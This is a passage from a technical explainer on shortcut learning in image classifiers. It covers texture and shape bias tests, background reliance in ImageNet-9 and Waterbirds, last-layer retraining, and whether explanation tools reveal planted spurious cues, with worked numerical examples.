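Removing colour had little effect on accuracy for everyday photographs but substantially lowered it for most of the medical collections, which include tissue samples, blood cells and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Smoothing the texture lowered accuracy moderately for tissue samples and blood cells, and only a little for skin lesions and photographs of the retina.

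In the aerial collections, smoothing the texture always caused a large drop in performance, and removing colour also caused a noticeable one. Shuffling mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. This makes sense because classes such as farmland or housing are patterns more than objects with an outline. Aerial classifiers that started from a network already trained on ImageNet were less sensitive to losing texture or colour, so some of the cues a network uses may come from its earlier training.

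A large loss of accuracy when a cue is removed does not show that the cue is a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues point out that colour helps doctors make a diagnosis. But colour could also reflect the dye or camera that one laboratory uses. An engineer cannot tell the two apart with greyscale pictures, and would need pictures of the same conditions from other laboratories.

### Did both alterations do the same damage?

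When a network loses accuracy on images altered to remove a cue, it may have relied heavily on that cue, or the alteration may have destroyed a lot of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that Burgert and colleagues did not separate these explanations when they compared shape with texture.

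Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations by measuring fine detail (texture) and edges (shape), with an untouched picture scoring 1 on each. The bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling with the 6 by 6 grid left a shape score of 0.18. These scores are not on a common scale and can be misleading. When Jiang and colleagues moved a picture sideways by five pixels, its shape scores dropped sharply, although anyone could still recognise the object.

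They propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart.

1. Describe each unaltered picture by a fixed list of measurements, namely the strength of coarse and fine patterns in 21 regions.
2. Find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories, and keep these combinations fixed.
3. Compute *J* = *S*_B / *S*_W for the unaltered pictures. *S*_B measures how far apart the categories are: for every picture, take the squared distance from its category's average to the overall average, and add these up. *S*_W measures the spread within categories: add up the squared distances from each picture to its category's average.
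4. Do the same for the altered pictures, using the same combinations, and compute

SDI = 1 − *J*(suppressed) / *J*(clean).

The index is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before and 1 if their averages are equal. Suppose two pictures of cats and two of trucks are each described by a single number.

| | Cats | Trucks | *S*_B | *S*_W | *J* | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 3 | 9, 11 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
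| Blurred | 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Distorted | 0, 4 | 8, 12 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |

In this example, blurring moves the two categories closer together and distortion spreads out the pictures within each category, but both have an SDI of 0.75. If a network kept 60% of its accuracy on the blurred pictures and 70% on the distorted ones, Jiang and colleagues would conclude that it relies more on the information that blurring removes.

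Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, on the same kind of 800-picture collection. They blurred and distorted the pictures to varying degrees and compared accuracy at similar SDI values. All five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance on texture than on shape.

This reversal is probably due more to the alterations, which Jiang and colleagues also changed, than to the index. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which softens edges as well as texture, and replaced shuffling with a distortion that bends the picture smoothly. Before matching by SDI, they tried a single setting, and four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under blurring and 72% under distortion. Matching changed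 the order only for EfficientNet.

The switch from shuffling to bending may matter most. Burgert and colleagues also tried Gaussian blur and got results similar to those with the bilateral filter. By the edge measures, bending destroyed about as much shape as shuffling. Yet the ResNet-50 of Jiang and colleagues kept 72% of its accuracy on bent pictures, while the ordinary ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues kept 28% on shuffled ones. This comparison is rough, because the two studies scored answers differently and may have used differently trained networks. But a network may handle a bent ear much better than an ear cut in two, because the bent ear is still in one piece.

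Jiang and colleagues chose the index's combinations of measurements using the same 800 pictures on which they computed *J*(clean), so some of the original separation may be due to chance. A different list of measurements might also rate the damage from blurring and bending differently. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements they used.

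### Losing a cue and meeting a contradictory one

Even perfect versions of these tests could disagree, because a conflict image sets one cue against another, while a suppression test removes a cue. Suppose a network computes 3*t* + 2*s* and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Here *t* is +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin, *s* is +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, and each is 0 when its cue is missing.

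An ordinary cat scores 5. Without its texture it scores 2, and without its shape it scores 3, so the network classifies all three images as cats. A cat with elephant skin scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as an elephant. This network always classifies by texture when the two cues conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. But removing either cue doesn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary animals.

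Conversely, a network can have a shape bias of 100% and still depend on texture. A network that computes 2*t* + 3*s* has this bias. Suppose that 40% of ordinary photographs show the animal behind a fence or bush that hides its shape, so the network recognises these animals by texture alone. If an engineer smooths the texture away, the network has to guess on these photographs, and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Conflict images would never reveal this dependence on texture, because they start from photographs that show the object clearly on a white background.

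Which test matters more depends on how people will use the classifier. Fog or a badly focused lens removes texture without replacing it. A photo of a cow on a beach is closer to a conflict image, because the background suggests the wrong animal.

### Models that also learn from language

Models that learn from pictures and text together tend to follow shape more often than ImageNet classifiers do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the cue-conflict images to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. When the models had to pick one of the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures may not apply to current products.

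Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by wording the question to ask for shape or for texture, with little effect on the model's accuracy. Its image-processing part must therefore have represented both cues, and the wording influenced which one determined the answer.

Other tests also link language to shape. In the suppression test, CLIP, which is trained with captions, was the network closest to people. In Kim and colleagues' pure-cue test, all three versions of CLIP they tested showed a preference for shape, but so did DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. CLIP also trains on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of language. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tests this effect more directly by adding language guidance to the training of image classifiers. The guided models shifted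 markedly towards shape, although the evidence again comes from images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

### What to measure in practice

Colour mattered little to ImageNet classifiers in all three main experiments. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones. Removing colour was the least harmful alteration for 11 of the 12 networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, and for all ten in the study by Jiang and colleagues, which also included five vision transformers.

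The evidence that training can change which cues a network uses is also strong. Training on repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and a newer training recipe more than doubled the accuracy it kept when local shape was disrupted. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, but their results do not contradict it. The studies disagree on whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture, and the answer changes with how the images are altered, even for the same type of network.

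An engineer can measure how the changes a particular classifier is likely to meet affect it, without needing a general answer about which cues classifiers rely on. For a classifier of aerial photographs, that might mean blurring the pictures as haze would and shifting their colours as a different camera would. It is useful to report the accuracy for each class at several strengths of each change. A single ratio such as shape bias does not show whether the classifier recognises either cue well.

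Comparing cues takes more work. An engineer should remove each cue in at least two ways, because shuffling and bending gave very different results for shape, and should test side effects such as false edges separately. The SDI can help match the strength of different alterations. Showing the altered pictures to people reveals whether the object is still recognisable. If the classifier may be used on objects with a misleading texture or colour, the engineer should also run a conflict test and count how many answers match each cue and how many match neither.

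## Birds recognised by their background

Backgrounds are much easier to test than texture because anyone with image-editing software can cut a bird out of a photograph and paste it onto another background. Two collections of edited photographs have become standard tests. ImageNet-9 measures how much networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on backgrounds. Waterbirds has a deliberate link between bird and background in its training pictures, so the shortcut is known in advance.

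### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. They used photographs in which annotators had drawn one box around the object, and separated the object from the background with an automatic tool. They then removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

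Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy whatever the new background shows. Xiao and colleagues therefore made two pasted versions of every test picture, one with a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. Both versions have the same flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures the effect of a background that doesn't fit the object.

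The table gives results for two ResNet-50 networks. Guessing would score 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original pictures, but the second network's background gap is more than twice as large as the first's. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first network benefited from having finer classes or more training pictures, and found that neither explained much of the difference.

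The background-only score is less reliable, because the size of the area covered to hide the object is a clue to its class. The team made these pictures by covering the object's box with a strip of the surrounding background. A network trained only on objects against black, with no scenery to learn from, still scored about 23% on them.

Xiao and colleagues also report that a network needed the background for about 35% of the test pictures: it labelled the original correctly but not the version with a random background. That figure is probably too high, since pasting the object onto a new background must cause some of the errors. The second network in the table, for example, lost more than six points even when the new background came from the right class.

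Researchers searched for the most harmful backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found one that changed the classifier's label to the background's class. Training on random backgrounds raised a network's accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the originals, where the background is a useful hint.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The classifier has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. About 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list the sizes of the four groups among the 4,795 training pictures:

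| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training pictures. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of those, so getting 40% of this group wrong lowers the average by about half a point.

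Later teams report worst-group accuracies between 63% and 76% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, so it is safest to compare a remedy with the baseline from the same study.

### Heatmaps on the lake and on the bird

Garg and colleagues use a network's own mistakes to find the groups. They train it briefly, split the pictures of each class into those it labelled correctly ("easy") and incorrectly ("hard"), and then train a separate output for each of the four sets. If the first round of training mostly picks up the background, its mistakes will mostly be pictures in which the background misleads. Let ρ be the share of pictures in which bird and background agree, and ε the share in which the network's answer departs from the background. The share of misleading backgrounds among the mistakes is then

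(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although such pictures make up only 5% of the collection. In practice, the "hard" outputs contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training.

They then made heatmaps for each output with Grad-CAM, which adds up a layer's feature maps, weighting each by how strongly the score responds to it:

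*H*ₚ = max(0, Σₖ *a*ₖ*F*ₖₚ).

Here *F*ₖₚ is the activity of feature map *k* at position *p*, and *a*ₖ is the average rate at which the score rises with that map's activity. For the "easy" waterbird output, the heatmaps mark the lake's surface and the wake behind the bird. For the "hard" one, they mark the bird's body, whether it is on water or in front of a forest. The paper shows five randomly chosen pictures per output, which illustrate the difference but are too few to measure it. The better worst-group accuracy is stronger evidence that the outputs use different cues.

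Garg and colleagues made no heatmaps for two of their five datasets because the shortcuts in them have no specific location in the image. One of the two consists of handwritten digits whose colour matches their class 99.5% of the time. A heatmap could only mark the digit, whether the network had used its colour or its shape. A network trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on this dataset.

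An overall colour cast is even worse, because it can make the heatmap highlight the wrong cue. Suppose a tint adds 0.4 to the heatmap at every position, and a bird covering a tenth of the picture adds 1 at the positions it covers. Averaged over the picture, the tint contributes 0.4 and the bird only 0.1. But the heatmap shows 1.4 on the bird and 0.4 everywhere else, so an engineer would probably conclude that the network had recognised the bird. Sorting pictures by mistakes does not have this weakness. On the coloured digits, 83.7% of those with the wrong colour for their class ended up in the "hard" outputs.

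Some heatmaps also mark misleading regions when the cue does have a location. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) delete patches of the picture instead of using these heatmaps. A vision transformer can process a picture with a patch missing, so the gap doesn't have to be filled. They delete each of the 196 patches in turn and record how far the confidence in the right label falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the object's box by the average for those inside. A ratio above 1 suggests a shortcut. This method would not expose a colour cast either, since the other 195 patches would still have the tint.

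*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training methods that use explanations to make a network rely more on the object. Its results suggest that reliance on a shortcut is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be separated from the object.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that mislabels waterbirds on land may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may represent the bird but give the background more weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues first replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, starting each from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

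| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On a grey background, all four networks recognise the birds about equally well. Even the network whose training images never showed a bird on the wrong background scores 94.0%.

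The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned to link water with waterbirds, but it does about as badly on real backgrounds as the network trained with 95% agreement. A poor worst-group figure therefore doesn't always mean that a network has learned a shortcut, since unfamiliar scenery can evidently confuse it too. The first row is the fairer comparison, because that network was trained on scenery that carried no information about the bird.

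If the bird is represented, it should be possible to correct the classifier without changing how it processes pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer.

1. Train the whole network on the training pictures in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take pictures that were not used in training and have labels for both bird and background. Keep the whole of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
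4. Run these pictures through the frozen network and record the activity *z*ᵢ of each unit before the last layer.
5. Fit a new last layer, which gives "waterbird" the probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + *b*)). Choose the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b* to minimise the usual loss plus λΣᵢ|*w*ᵢ|. The added penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random selections and average the weights.

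The only setting to tune is λ, the strength of the penalty. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. A method that changes the loss during training and needs a background label for every training picture reached 91.4%. On the celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

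Retraining lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, but whether it lowers accuracy depends on the mix of pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and published the accuracy for every group.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.56% | 95.56% |
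| Landbirds on water | 86.49% | 91.33% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.86% | 92.55% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.53% | 95.07% |

Weighted by the groups' shares of the training pictures, these figures average 98.1% with the original last layer and 95.3% with the new one. On the unweighted test set, where both backgrounds are equally common for each kind of bird, the average rises from 91.2% to 93.5%. The new layer is therefore the better choice when the backgrounds change, but not for pictures that resemble the training set.

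### Was the bird represented all along?

The frozen layers did not change, so their activity already contained whatever the new last layer uses to recognise a waterbird on land. The most direct interpretation is that the original network represented the bird, but its last layer relied on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is consistent with a last layer that adds the evidence from the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight.

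The networks may have learned to represent birds before they saw any Waterbirds pictures, because they had already trained on ImageNet, which has 52 classes of bird according to Xiao and colleagues. If so, the diagnosis of this network would still hold, but the broader claim that a network learns the core cue even from biased pictures would be weaker. Kirichenko and colleagues do have some evidence for the broader claim, since the networks in their experiments with pairs of digits and garments had no earlier training.

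Another possible explanation is that information about the bird had been lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important properties before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to selected units from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. Adding earlier layers should not help if the last layer's input always contained everything useful.

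This interpretation also fits texture less well. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on them gives 81%, so retraining the last layer alone cannot correct most of the preference for texture.

### Units that respond to both cues

Retraining the last layer can only raise or lower the weight of whole units. If one unit responds to both the object and the shortcut, changing its weight cannot remove the shortcut and keep the object.

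Le and colleagues found such units in a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Nearly half of the benign photographs, but none of the malignant ones, show coloured patches stuck to the skin. Some units responded only to the patch and others only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch if the picture contained one and to the lesion otherwise. The new last layer dropped units that responded only to the patch but kept some of the third kind. This evidence comes from activity maps for a few example pictures, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

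Their accuracy figures also show that worst-group accuracy can make a remedy look better than it is. To test the network on every combination, they pasted patches onto some malignant photographs. The worst group was malignant lesions without a patch, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. The average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so the network had mostly become more likely to answer "malignant". For birds on land, the same average rose from 86.2% to 94.1%, which is a real improvement.

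In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) replace this visual inspection with the neuron spurious score, which measures how much a single unit depends on a shortcut cue. They use it to study where convolutional networks and vision transformers encode shortcuts, because existing remedies work in some cases and fail in others. Units that respond to both the shortcut and the object would explain part of that pattern. A new last layer can ignore units that depend only on the shortcut, but ignoring a mixed unit also loses information about the object.

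Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* that retraining a model or labelling more data is often impractical in fields such as medical diagnosis. They propose a lightweight remedy that uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using a few features from a large dictionary. If the object and the shortcut ended up in different features, an engineer could suppress the shortcut features without removing those for the object.

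### Removing the background partway through

Information about a cue can also spread from the cue's place in the picture to other positions in the network. *Inference Dynamics* traces this spread by removing the cue after the network has started processing it.

1. Run the network on the original picture and on a copy without the cue, such as the same bird on a different background.
2. Choose a layer. In the run on the original picture, replace the activity at the cue's positions with the activity from the other run.
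3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compute

*W* = (*s*_original − *s*_replaced) / (*s*_original − *s*_without),

where *s* is the score for the label that the network gave the original picture. If *W* is 1, the replacement works as well as removing the cue from the picture. If it is 0, the replacement has no effect. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 6 on water and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, *W* is 0.9. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, *W* is 0.1, and the network is still using water that is no longer represented at the water's own positions.

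On Waterbirds, *W* fell to a low value and stayed low in 90.8% of the tested pictures with a ResNet-50 and 93.1% with a vision transformer. This happened at a median of about 60% of the way through the network. In most pictures, the cue's effects had begun to spread to other positions before *W* fell.

Some of this follows from how the networks are built. In a deep convolutional layer, each position depends on a large part of the picture, so the activity at the bird's position already reflects the water around it. Many vision transformers predict the label from a separate summary token, which the replacement leaves untouched because the token has no position in the picture. The point in the network where the change happens is more informative, because it limits how late a local correction can work.

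The paper also compares remedies by how close they bring a network's output to its output without the cue. The distance was 0.89 after ordinary training and 0.61 after last-layer retraining, where 0 means the cue has no effect. By the paper's definition, ordinary training should score exactly 1, so it is unclear how to read the scale. The same retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%. If these figures are right, retraining the last layer corrects most of the wrong labels but leaves much of the background's influence on the output.

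The paper's own remedy, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer for each picture from those before *W* collapses, and replaces the contents of the cue's positions with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. This raised worst-group accuracy to 93.8%, compared with 85.7% for removing the background from the picture itself, and lowered the remaining distance to 0.14. But Evidence Reset needs an outline of the cue for every picture it processes, including after deployment, while last-layer retraining needs background labels only for the pictures used to fit the new layer.

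## Can people spot a cue they were not told about?

Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds works because the engineers already know that the background is the problem. Someone handed a finished classifier may not know what to suspect. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to approve a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital's tag. The researchers tested whether the usual explanation tools would help her find out.

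### Planting a tag, stripes or a blur

The team used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class of the training pictures: a small tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put a tag reading "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

A network may ignore a planted cue, so the team measured reliance with a spurious score:

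1. Take pictures without the cue and keep those that the network does not assign to the cue's class.
2. Add the cue to each of them and run the network again.
3. Compute the share that the network now assigns to the cue's class.

Suppose a network labels 160 untagged X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty". If adding a tag changes the label to "pre-puberty" for 144 of them, the score is 144/160 = 0.9. If the label changes for only 8, the score is 0.05. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They compared only these two kinds, so the results may not hold for a network with a score of 0.5.

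Anyone who can compute this score already knows the cue. The experiment asks whether an explanation could lead to the cue without that knowledge.

### Gradients, concept vectors and influential pictures

Four of the tools make heatmaps from the gradient, which is the rate at which a class's score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. The simplest heatmap shows the size of this rate at every pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture:

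*M*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*F*(*x* + *n*ᵢ),

where *F* is the score, *x* the picture and *n*ᵢ random noise. The team used 50 copies. They also tried integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from black, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a class's score is to a property that the engineer names. The engineer collects pictures with the property and trains a linear classifier to distinguish them from other pictures using a layer's activity. The classifier's weights form the concept vector *v*. The sensitivity is ∇*F* · *v*, the rate at which the score *F* rises as the activity moves in the direction of *v*. If the score is 2*t* + 0.5*b*, where unit *t* responds to tags and unit *b* to bones, the gradient is (2, 0.5). The sensitivity is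 then 2 for the tag vector (1, 0) and 0.5 for the bone vector (0, 1). For the hand X-rays, a radiologist labelled pictures for concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints.

Influence ranking looks for the training pictures that most affect the network's loss on a given test picture. The influence of training picture *i* on test picture *t* is

*I* = −*g*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ,

where *g*ₜ and *g*ᵢ are the gradients of the loss on each picture with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a model with a single weight, *g*ₜ = 2, *g*ᵢ = 3 and *H* = 6 give *I* = −1. Giving the training picture slightly more weight would therefore lower the loss on the test picture. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a simpler linear model that they had trained to imitate the network.

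### Heatmaps that mark the tag in either network

To compare heatmaps, the team used an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the faulty network's heatmap for a picture with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. High values are good.
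- **Unknown cue:** the faulty network's heatmap for a picture without the cue, against a normal network's heatmap for the same picture. High values mean that nothing would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** the normal network's heatmap for a picture with the cue, against the faulty network's. High values mean that a sound network could look faulty.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

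| | Tag, SmoothGrad | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, SmoothGrad | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

When a picture contained the tag, the faulty network's heatmaps marked it reasonably well. They mostly failed to mark the blurred background. (An appendix table gives 0.84 for what appears to be the same comparison with SmoothGrad and blur, so the low figure needs some caution.)

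Guided backpropagation scored best on the known tag, but its heatmaps also differed least between faulty and normal networks. Earlier research found that methods of this type produce much the same heatmap whatever the network's later layers have learned. If so, guided backpropagation may highlight the tag mainly because the tag is conspicuous.

The other methods had a similar problem. On the dog photographs, the similarity between plain gradient heatmaps and the ideal heatmap that marks only the tag was 0.76 for normal networks and 0.71 for faulty ones. A heatmap that marks a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag, so it mattered that Lapuschkin and colleagues went on to remove the copyright tag from their horse pictures.

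The values for unknown cues are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.39 means that the two networks' heatmaps differed on untagged X-rays, but an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its heatmap with. The heatmaps of two normal networks with different starting weights would also differ to some extent, and without knowing how similar those are, it is hard to say whether 0.39 is low.

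TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the team tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks, so those tests did not reveal that a network relied on the tag.

Influence ranking also helped only if someone chose a test picture that contained the cue. The faulty network's most influential training pictures for that test picture then often contained the cue too. A common check on this method is the share of those training pictures that belong to the test picture's own class. The faulty network scored higher on this check, probably because the cue occurred in only one class, so an engineer who relied on it would have trusted the faulty network more.

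### Two hundred people decide whether to deploy

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 knew the field well, and 99 had little or no familiarity with it. The team warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw a network's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. The table gives the median ratings.

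| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty network. With a warning, only the TCAV group did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other tools are ineffective even for people who know what to look for.

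The median ratings suggest that people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV noticed something even without a warning. Among people who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, and the differences from the group without explanations were statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV users still rated the normal network 4. People who used influence ranking gave the normal network a 3 as well, so they may simply have become more sceptical.

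The warning may also have helped TCAV users less than it seems. It lowered their median rating by one point for both networks, so the gap between normal and faulty stayed at one point. They may have rejected the faulty network because they had become more cautious in general, not better at telling the two apart. One-point differences can also be misleading, since participants who were warned but saw no explanations rated the faulty network higher than the normal one.

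A median rating does not show how many people found the cue. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same median as five 3s, although two people in the first group firmly rejected the network. The participants also wrote down their reasons, so counting those who named the cue would answer the question more directly.

### A trained detector in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people cannot see it. They also objected to the similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, perfect heatmaps scored 1 on the known-cue measure and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training pictures, so they cannot show which kind of tool is best.

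Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier that looks at an explanation and decides whether it came from a faulty network.

1. Plant a cue and train 100 faulty networks and 100 normal ones, each from different starting weights.
2. Make explanations with 70 networks of each kind, and train the detector to tell the two kinds apart.
3. Test the detector on new pictures explained with the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

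The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For an ideal detector, the average loss in bits is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never coincide. Real detectors were rarely good enough for this relationship to hold, so the team used accuracy instead.

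The researchers tested three methods: integrated gradients, a form of influence ranking, and a method that reads concepts from a network's activity. The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture.

| Collection and cue | Heatmaps | Influence | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
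| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score is better than chance. On 3dshapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even with heatmaps of pictures that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the cue's class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person might use.

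This shows that the information exists, but the engineer in the original example could not extract it the same way. The detector was trained on 140 networks that somebody had already sorted into faulty and normal, and tested on networks with the same planted cue, whereas she has one network and no examples of its fault. The method would help her if a detector trained on squares and stripes could also identify networks that rely on a hospital tag, but these experiments do not test that.

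### Grouping pictures by their path through the network

Some tools have recovered planted cues in a form people can see. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, put a red patch on 90% of cat pictures and a blue patch on 90% of dog pictures. Their network was right on 96.5% of test pictures with the same arrangement. When they gave the patches random colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing.

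To see how the network grouped the pictures, they recorded the activity of four layers for 10,000 pictures and sorted each layer's activity into two or three clusters. A picture's path is the list of clusters it falls into. Three paths covered nearly all the pictures:

| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
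| 1, 0, 0, 2 | 416 | 431 | many colours |

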